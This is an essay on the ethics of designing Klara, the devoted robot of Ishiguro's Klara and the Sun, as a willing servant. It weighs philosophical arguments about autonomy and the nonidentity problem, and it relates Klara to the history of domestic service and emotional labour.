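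People who aren't sure which moral theory is true can use a more cautious argument. Schwitzgebel and Garza advise designers to avoid anything that would be heinous according to any reasonable theory with substantial support among experts. Utilitarians wouldn't usually think it heinous not to make one more happy robot, but many other philosophers would be appalled if someone made a happy slave. So a company that isn't sure should not build Klara. This seems sensible, though it can't show that the utilitarians are wrong.

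### If Klara would not otherwise exist

The makers could also argue that there was no earlier Klara for them to harm. If they had designed an AF who put herself first, they would have made somebody else, and Klara would never have existed. This defence would work even if Klara's life were only moderately good.

Petersen asks who would be wronged, and calls the question "dizzying". Philosophers call this the nonidentity problem, and Derek Parfit wrote its best-known discussion. Petersen's example is the miller's daughter who promises her first child to Rumpelstiltskin. Without the promise she would never have married the king, so that child would never have been born. As long as the child would rather live with Rumpelstiltskin than not exist, the promise seems to harm nobody. Petersen agrees that this is hard to believe.

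Petersen concedes that it may be wrong to make a servant instead of someone who would have a better life. But a company can often make both, and then making the servant only adds a worthwhile life to the world, even if it isn't the best possible one. Ordinary parents do the same. He argues that if adding such lives were wrong, the birth of each dolphin would make the world a little worse.

Schwitzgebel replies with the example of a couple who agree to have a child only on condition that they can painlessly kill it when it is nine, to spend the money on other things. The child has nine happy years and might well prefer them to nothing, but the parents clearly act wrongly. He says the same of raising children for their organs, as in *Never Let Me Go*. These cases show that giving someone a happy life doesn't excuse everything done to them. But they also involve killing someone who already exists,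 which would be wrong whatever anyone had agreed beforehand, whereas Klara's makers do nothing more to her after they sell her.

Klara's makers created her in order to sell her, so her case is closer to one that Bales takes from the philosopher Gregory Kavka. In it, a couple decide to have a child only so that they can sell it into slavery. The child will be glad to be alive, and the couple would otherwise have had no child. Bales thinks that they still act wrongly, and he is surely right.

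One can object that the enslaved child would suffer and Klara doesn't. So suppose that before conceiving, the parents arrange for the child to love being a slave. This is better for the child, who will be happier. But the parents have only made their product easier to manage, so it would be odd to think much better of them.

Bales also rejects the defence's assumption that an act can be wrong only if it leaves someone worse off. If a husband changes his wife's restaurant order while she is in the restroom because he thinks she should eat something healthier, she may be no worse off, but he still shouldn't have done it, because the choice was hers. Bales borrows an idea from Doran Smolkin to explain how creating someone can wrong her. Roughly, you wrong a person by creating her if you cause her life to lack some of the central goods she needs to flourish, and Bales believes that autonomy is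 one of them. If so, Klara herself has grounds for complaint, although she never complains.

The makers' defence also assumes that any change to Klara's desires would have produced somebody else. That is plausible for a drastic change, and Bales agrees that a servant and a robot with no wish to serve would presumably be different individuals. But a smaller change, such as making Klara a little readier to speak up for herself while keeping her curiosity, kindness and fondness for children, might have left her the same individual. A shy woman can truthfully say that she might have been more confident. If Klara can say the same, the makers could have given her a better character and chose not to.

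### Slavery, autonomy, manipulation and purpose

Other critics of designed servants object for different reasons than Schwitzgebel. Some of these reasons would count against selling Klara in a shop but not against designing her to be devoted, while others would count against almost any attempt to make an artificial person.

In 2006, Mark Walker described a robot much like Klara. His Mary Poppins 3000 is a robot nanny whose highest goal is to look after two particular children, Jack and Jill. Once switched on, it hurries to the children's house and begs to be let in. In a passage that Petersen quotes, Walker calls it a "happy slave" and says that its makers have robbed it of the ability to choose and carry out its own plan for its life. Klara has a little more freedom because her makers didn't tell her which child to love, although the Mother buys her in a shop, while the nanny goes to the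 children of its own accord.

If slavery means owning a person, Klara is a slave and Walker is right. But ownership can't be the whole objection to her design. Bales points out that willing servants don't need owners, because they would serve anyway. If the company had given Klara away and the law had let her leave, her makers would still have decided what she would want.

Bales himself thinks the wrong is a violation of autonomy, or appropriate self-government, which he thinks designed servants lack in two ways. First, their desires depend entirely on someone else's. A robot that cleans because you want a clean room and cooks because you want dinner has no point of view of its own from which to decide what is worth doing. Second, somebody chose their desires in order to make them subordinates. Everyone's desires have outside causes, but Bales thinks this kind of cause diminishes autonomy.

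The first half of this fits Klara only in part, because Bales's argument is about servants with no desires unrelated to their service, and Klara loves the view from the window for its own sake. Bales allows that a being with a broader range of desires might keep its autonomy. The second half fits her very well, because her makers gave her a wish to serve so that she would sell. Bales calls this a failure to respect her agency.

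It also helps Bales explain why designing Klara is different from breeding retrievers. A retriever often wants to keep fetching long after its owner has had enough, so its desires aren't just a reflection of the owner's. A dog also lacks the kind of mind that could choose a career, which Klara very likely has.

The philosopher Maciej Musiał, as Schwitzgebel summarizes him, objects that the inequality between a designer and a designed person impairs the designed person's autonomy and freedom and makes it harder for them to form their own identity. The objection has some force, because human children can argue with their parents, but Klara never meets her makers and doesn't seem to know what they decided about her. Bales, however, doubts that choosing someone's desires before she exists is enough to violate her autonomy. He doesn't think his own autonomy would suffer if it turned out that a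 god had designed him. He suspects that what matters is whether the designer had the created person's flourishing in mind and left her free to decide how to pursue it.

Bartek Chomanski avoids the nonidentity problem by objecting to the designers' character. He thinks they display manipulativeness, the vice of being too ready to arrange other people's choices for them. They can have this vice even if their servants are autonomous and better off alive. This seems a fair description of a company that designs a person to want what it sells. But the objection is more about the company than about Klara, and a reader who finishes the last scene feeling that Klara deserved better isn't mainly worried that her makers were bad people.

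The objection may also be too broad. Musiał (2024), in *Can we design artificial persons without being manipulative?*, argues that it also applies to artificial workers who could resign and have a life outside their jobs, because somebody would still have chosen their desire to work. He thinks designers can avoid manipulativeness only by choosing no desires or by leaving them to chance. The second option might produce a companion who enjoyed hurting children, though Musiał accepts that preventing this could justify some manipulativeness. There was surely nothing wrong with making Klara kind. If the objection applies equally to her kindness, it doesn't identify what is special about devotion.

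Pruss (2026) takes the broadest view in *We should not make human-like AI*. He argues that we make artefacts to serve our purposes, and that making a person for a purpose treats that person as a mere means, even if the purpose is for the person to live freely. He also thinks that nobody has the right to decide another person's basic purposes.

By this standard, Klara's makers did wrong, but so would someone who built a robot, gave it an education and a flat, and wished it luck. It is hard to believe that the two are equally bad. Human parents often have a second child partly to keep the first one company, and most people forgive them if they also love the child for its own sake. Klara's makers hoped a customer would love her, but they would have sold her either way.

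Pruss also thinks that we have a duty to keep a person alive if this doesn't strain limited resources too much, and that a digital person would eventually cost very little to keep in decent conditions. He treats this as a reason not to make such people, because the duty could last forever. Klara runs on sunlight and asks for almost nothing, so her family could hardly have claimed that they couldn't afford to keep her.

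Of these accounts, Schwitzgebel's and the second half of Bales's seem to fit Klara best. Schwitzgebel's explains that Klara lacks a sense of her own worth, though she sees the worth of everyone else in the house. Bales's explains why this is her makers' fault and not just an unlucky temperament, since they left that sense out to suit themselves. Together, the two accounts don't require Klara to be unhappy for her to have been wronged, and they still allow people to make kind or helpful robots.

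Both accounts depend on some disputed ideas. Bales assumes that autonomy depends partly on a person's history and relationships, and he acknowledges that he may be wrong to condemn willing servants. Someone who thinks that only happiness matters can reject both accounts. The novel includes so little about the makers that we have to infer their motives from the shop.

### What the makers could have built

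The Self-Respect Design Policy doesn't oblige anyone to make artificial people. Schwitzgebel says that designers can follow it either by giving artificial people self-respect or by making something that lacks humanlike moral standing. If such standing requires consciousness, a company that wants an obedient companion should make sure that the companion isn't conscious.

When nobody can tell, he applies another rule from his work with Garza, which is to avoid making AIs whose moral standing is unclear. People who treat such an AI as a person may sacrifice real human interests for a machine that feels nothing, and people who treat it as a machine may be enslaving or killing someone. He concludes from the two rules that nobody should design an AI to be safe and aligned without knowing that it lacks humanlike standing. Nobody in the novel knows whether AFs have that standing.

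Schwitzgebel thinks it could be reasonable to set the policy aside if all of humanity were in danger and the only way to save it were to make one safe and aligned superintelligent AI with humanlike standing. He doesn't say how much smaller an emergency could be and still justify an exception. The loneliness of teenagers who study at home is a real problem, but their parents could do a good deal about it without creating a new kind of person, for example by letting them spend more time with neighbors their own age.

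An AF without a mind could still have reminded Josie to take her medicine and listened to her complaints, though it might not have understood her nearly as well. It couldn't have loved her, and it probably wouldn't have gone to the barn. That would have been a loss to Josie, particularly if Klara's pleas had anything to do with her recovery. But the makers were selling companionship, not trying to save Josie's life, and they could have tried to do that without making someone who would be hurt if it went badly.

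Klara's makers could also have made an AF with a mind and the freedom to leave. It would have been much harder to sell, since no parent could be sure it would stay. It might have got bored with Josie, or quarrelled with her after the party and gone home with Rick. But when Josie asked through the window whether it really wanted to come, the answer would not have been settled in advance.

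## Klara and the history of the loving servant

Employers wished for a helper who would never want to leave long before anyone could build one. *"Klara and the Sun" and the Fantasy of the Servant Who Loves You Back* (Electric Literature, 2021) argues that Klara fulfils that wish. She works out of love, asks for nothing, and blames nobody when the family has finished with her. On this reading, the ending is much more darkly ironic than early reviewers supposed, because Klara feels in the Yard what employers always hoped their servants would feel.

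The philosophers who compare Klara to a slave mostly ask whether it is wrong to design such a person. The essayist is more interested in who would want one, and looks for the answer in the history of domestic service.

### From Clara Lane to Mildred

Klara reminded the essayist of Clara Lane, a servant in Catharine Maria Sedgwick's American novel *Live and Let Live* (1837). Its heroine is a white girl whose impoverished family sends her out to work as a servant. Sedgwick wanted to teach mistresses to be compassionate and servants to practise "self-denying benevolence". Her model servant is Clara, a Black woman who has nursed all of Mrs Hyde's children through their illnesses and borne their tempers patiently. She has "knit herself into the hearts of the children", Sedgwick writes, and become a second mother to them. Sedgwick also calls her Mammy, the name of a racist stock character who wants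 nothing more than to look after a white family.

The shared name is probably a coincidence, but the two characters have much in common. Klara also makes excuses for unkind children and watches over a sick one. Real Life's *Routine Care* describes her lingering outside the bedroom door while Josie sleeps, listening for any change in the girl's breathing.

According to the essayist, employers turned this fantasy into a job requirement. Writers of handbooks for housewives, and charities such as the Society for the Encouragement of Faithful Domestics, expected real servants to behave like devoted friends. The housekeeping writer Catharine Beecher called housewives the "missionary mothers" of their servants. George Fitzhugh, who defended slavery, compared master and slave to parent and child. Employers offered affection and expected servants to accept it in place of fair pay and freedom, so a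 servant who wanted a day off or left for better wages seemed ungrateful.

The fantasy of the loving servant outlasted slavery. In the twentieth century, Black women waited on street corners in the Bronx for white housewives to hire them by the day or the hour, while films and television kept showing cheerful Mammies whose employers adored them.

The playwright Alice Childress let a servant answer back in *Like One of the Family* (1956), a book of conversations she first published in Paul Robeson's newspaper, *Freedom*. In one, Mildred, a Black domestic worker, tells her friend Marge about an employer who gushed over her in front of company. Mildred replied that the employer might be fond of her but didn't love her, and that "the family eats in the dining room and I eat in the kitchen."

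Emory Libraries' *Like One of the Family* (2021) reproduces the end of the conversation, which is more practical. Mildred says the family would replace her if she dropped dead. She says that after a day of scrubbing, cooking and ironing, she feels like a servant rather than a weekend guest, and would like a raise. She also asks her employer to stop talking about her in her presence. The employer apologises and promises to speak to her husband about the raise, and that evening the little girl of the house says please when she wants bread and jam.

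Much of this could be about Klara. The New York Review of Books notes that she stands beside the refrigerator while Josie and the Mother have their morning coffee. When Rick visits, she sits with her back to him and Josie. Klara tells Josie that it is now her duty to be Josie's best friend. "You're my AF," Josie replies. "That's different." In the shop, the adults discuss whether a B3 would be better while Klara listens. But Klara would never ask for a raise, and it is hard to imagine how she would use the money.

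The essayist brings the history up to date with *Work Won't Love You Back*, in which the labour journalist Sarah Jaffe describes how employers in many trades now expect people to love their jobs. During the pandemic, critics called teachers selfish for refusing to work in unsafe conditions. Politicians praised service workers as "essential" while still debating whether they deserved a living wage. Jaffe warns that such devotion leaves people "exploited, exhausted, and alone". The essayist sees Klara's fate in those words, though Klara would probably say she had simply done her job.

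### Love as part of the job

The sociologist Arlie Hochschild called part of this work emotional labour. A worker does emotional labour when her job requires her to manage her own feelings, or the display of them, to produce a certain feeling in someone else. A flight attendant who smiles at a rude passenger is doing it, and so is a nanny who stays cheerful through a tantrum. Hochschild observed that continuing to show a feeling one doesn't have is a strain. People may relieve it by changing either what they show or what they feel.

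Klara does emotional labour in this sense in the shop, where AFs have to smile at customers whatever happens. She does much less of it with Josie, because Klara doesn't have to pretend to care. Her makers reduced the strain of pretending by building a companion who would feel what the job required.

The essayist is slightly wrong to call Klara an "empty vessel" and to describe a society that makes its workers perform love, "however artificial or inauthentic". Employers could already get that performance from human servants, who might stop once they were back in the kitchen, but Klara is worth more to them because her love is sincere.

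The family doesn't have to return the servant's affection. *Unrequited Labour of Care in Kazuo Ishiguro's Klara and the Sun* (Misra, 2023) describes a world that manipulates workers into caring sincerely while encouraging the people they care for to treat that care as merely a paid service. Josie isn't that cold, since she confides in Klara for years, but her goodbye comes close.

Ishiguro worked in care before he wrote about it. In *Portrait of the Robot as a Young Woman* (2021), an essay for The New York Review of Books, Jane Hu recalls that he worked for a London homelessness charity between 1979 and 1982, and later felt "vaguely guilty" about how much it had helped his fiction. Hu finds the labour of caring for others throughout his novels. Stevens the butler and the bellboys of *The Unconsoled* (1995) let their work keep them from the people they might have loved. Kathy, in *Never Let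 Me Go*, looks after other clones as they give up their organs, until she has to give up her own.

These characters all lose something they wanted, or would have wanted had they thought about it in time. Kathy has happy memories of her childhood, before she understood what would happen to her. Hu points out that Klara has no such memories, because she has always known what her job is. That makes her life narrower than theirs, but it also makes it harder to name how her devotion harmed her, apart from the fluid she lost and the risks she took for Josie.

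### Melania Housekeeper

Josie's house also has a human servant, whom Klara calls Melania Housekeeper, using her job as a surname. Melania speaks broken English, dislikes having a robot follow her, and tells Klara, "Quit follow me AF get lost!" Later she threatens to dismantle Klara if Klara makes things worse for Josie. Melania is also a good judge of character, and calls Capaldi a creep before Klara learns what he is building.

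Ying reads Klara and Melania together as a portrait of racialised labour, meaning work that a society leaves to people of certain races. She notes that Melania's name comes from a Greek word for black or dark, that Melania stays at the margins of the story, and that only she and Klara have service jobs in the house. The Mother has something cruel about her mouth when she makes Klara imitate Josie at the waterfall, and the scene reminds Ying of a minstrel show. A name and an accent are rather weak evidence of Melania's race, and Ying concedes that Klara looks French. Her point about their work is better supported, because Melania cleans the house and Klara keeps Josie company, and the Mother relies on both without treating either as an equal.

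Hu thinks that Melania is there partly to separate housework from emotional work, though she doubts that the separation holds in practice. It doesn't hold for Melania, who is fiercely protective of Josie, although nobody designed her to be and cleaning doesn't require it. The old fantasy was right that a servant could love the child of the house, but wrong that such a servant would have no other wishes. Melania is bad-tempered, has opinions about her employer's friends, and eventually leaves for California.

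We never learn why she goes, but she is free to leave. Human servants had some bargaining power because a family whose housekeeper left had to find another or do its own cleaning. Klara has none, since she can't leave and would never threaten to.

### Wishes that nobody had to deny

Mildred's reply works because her employer is wrong to say that affection is enough for Mildred, who wants more money. The fantasy of the loving servant harmed real people who wanted things it left out, such as wages, free evenings and families of their own. Klara doesn't seem to want these things, and if someone pointed out that the family ate in the dining room, she might reply that she didn't eat.

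The history of human servants can't establish that anyone harmed Klara. It shows how employers harmed those servants, and we have to check whether each harm applies to her. She was never hungry or overworked, and she had no children of her own to leave at home while she looked after someone else's. A few of the harms do apply. The shop separated her from Rosa, and nobody stopped her when she withdrew to the Utility Room, where she had much less to look at. These are real losses, though small beside what human servants went through.

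The history gives us reason to be suspicious when an employer says a servant is happy. Slaveholders said so constantly, and it suited them to believe it. We should doubt Klara's contentment if we had only the Mother's word for it. Klara's own word is much better evidence, but it doesn't settle the matter the way Mildred's can. Although Klara narrates the whole novel, we still can't be sure how much of what she says about her own good comes from the people who made her.

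The reading is more convincing about the makers and the buyers. A family that can afford an AF and a housekeeper could presumably pay a person to keep a lonely teenager company. But a human companion might want a raise, get bored with Josie, or leave to get married, as generations of paid companions did. An AF won't, and that must be a large part of the appeal. The essayist mentions the "servant problem", the old complaint that good help is hard to find. Employers could have solved much of it by paying more, but the makers of AFs solved it by removing the servant's reasons to complain.

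This explanation fits the company better than it fits Josie, who is fourteen, wants a friend, and worries about taking Klara against her will. The Nation offers a less comfortable explanation that does fit her, that affection growing out of our own loneliness may always remain selfish. Josie could therefore end up treating Klara like a servant even though she wanted a friend.

The fantasy may also harm people other than Klara. *Programmed for Sacrifice* (2026), a paper for the American Academy of Religion's annual meeting, asks how far programming AI to be servile reinforces the social habits that leave some groups with undervalued work and treat them as disposable. A family that had lived with Klara might well come to find Melania, the housekeeper, rude by comparison. The novel never shows this, but Melania would be the one harmed if it happened.

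### Klara as an example to others

Some critics admire the devotion that others, reading Klara as a servant, find sinister. Ganteau (2023), in *The Poetics and Ethics of Attention in Contemporary British Narrative*, treats attention as an ethical matter, a way of opening oneself to someone else's reality. He compares Klara's story with Ian McEwan's *Machines Like Me* (2019), which is also about an android. Likhovid (2024), reviewing the book in *Paying Attention to Attention*, explains that Ganteau finds rigid, automatic attention in McEwan's novel and fluid, empathetic attention in Ishiguro's.

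By this standard Klara does better than anyone else in the house. She studies what each of them fears and needs, while they show very little curiosity about her. Runstedler, in *Artificial Friends, Attentional Anxieties, and Intelligent Systems*, makes a similar point about the robots of recent fiction, whose attentiveness makes human lapses more obvious. He adds that people exploit the robots for this attentiveness.

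Likhovid objects that Ganteau treats attention as purely good, when it can turn into something like surveillance. Klara's attention nearly did, since the Mother planned to use everything Klara had noticed about Josie to replace the girl.

*Posthuman Encounters and Patterns of Care in Klara and the Sun* (Leblond, 2024) also bases its reading on care. Leblond calls a meeting between a human and a machine posthuman if the human is no longer automatically the one who matters. Klara cares for Josie, and gets readers to care for her in turn by telling her own story. Leblond shows that Klara learns to do this partly from other people's stories, such as Beggar Man's.

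Leblond doesn't idealise this, and concedes that humans designed Klara to care. She also says that readers recoil at the thought of Capaldi copying Josie but forget that the plan would erase Klara.

Leblond's account of the Yard directly challenges the servant reading. She thinks we first react with indignation, and rather enjoy it, because condemning the family is easy. It is harder to accept that Klara may be content in a "perfectly non-human" way, with her memories to put in order and a wide sky in which she can follow the Sun all day. If we insist that she must be miserable because we would be, we care about her only as a sort of human being.

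This is a good warning against reading Klara as another Mildred. But Leblond also says that Klara in the Yard sounds "quite like an elderly person" whose life story is complete, so her contentment can't be that alien. An old man may be happy in a nursing home with a view of the garden, but his children should still visit him. The idea that human standards don't apply to Klara's contentment would also conveniently excuse the family that left her in a dump.

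Another difficulty with treating Klara as a moral example is that Clara Lane was one too. Sedgwick put Clara in the novel so that real servants would copy her. Whether Klara is a good example therefore depends largely on who is supposed to learn from her. The Mother and Josie would be better people if they paid as much attention to others as Klara does. Melania already does a great deal for other people, so telling her to be more like Klara would be telling her to stop complaining.

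The psychologist Carol Gilligan, whose *In a Different Voice* (1982) did much to start the modern philosophy of care, thought that people who care well eventually learn to look after themselves as well as others. Klara never learns this. We can admire how closely she attends to other people without wanting anyone to copy her lack of care for herself.

### What the family owed her

The Mother had already paid for Klara, but that money went to the shop, whereas Mildred herself gets the wages her employer pays for a week's work.

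On the servant reading, it doesn't matter that Klara never asked for anything. Suppose a hospital discovered that one of its nurses loved the work enough to do it for nothing. If it stopped paying her, it would be cheating her, even if she carried on without complaint. Likewise, if a real Clara Lane had been as devoted as Sedgwick's, Mrs Hyde would still have owed her a wage, and some provision for when she was too old to work.

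Employers who call a servant one of the family usually want to avoid the obligations of both an employer and a relative. When the Mother sends Capaldi away, she speaks of "our Klara", which sounds like family. Families are supposed to find an ageing relative somewhere to live and visit them now and then. If Klara was an employee instead, the household owed her something for several years of work, day and night. It could have given her things she had a use for, such as a sunny window, repairs when she could no longer walk, and news of Josie. As far as we know, she got none of these after she left the house. The Mother did protect her from Capaldi, which was kind and met part of the household's obligation to her, whether she was family or an employee.

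Ganteau's reading suggests that Klara was owed something more modest, some of the attention she had given everyone else. Someone could have asked her where she wanted to go. She would probably have said she didn't mind, but people who know each other well sometimes ask again.

On Leblond's reading, the family owed Klara a retirement that suited her, whether or not it would suit a human being. The Yard does suit her in some ways, since it has more sky than the Utility Room and is quiet enough for her to go through her memories. But nothing suggests that anyone chose it because it suited her. To take her non-human tastes seriously, the family would have had to find out what they were, which takes more effort than giving her what a person would like.

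Readers who doubt that Klara feels anything will think the family owed her nothing, and none of these critics gives them much reason to change their minds.

It would also be unfair to hold the Mother alone responsible for what Klara is owed. *Programmed for Sacrifice* examines structural harm, which comes from how a society is arranged rather than from one person's cruelty. Nobody in the novel mentions a home for retired AFs, and the company that profits from selling them doesn't seem to take them back. The Mother had already lost one daughter and nearly lost another, and she had to choose between letting Capaldi open Klara up for study and leaving Klara to her slow fade.

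But the slow fade didn't have to happen in a scrapyard. On the trip to the city, Josie said she wanted Klara to have sole use of her room and to come and go as she pleased. A few years later Josie left for college, and the room with Klara's favourite view of the sunset was presumably empty for most of the year.
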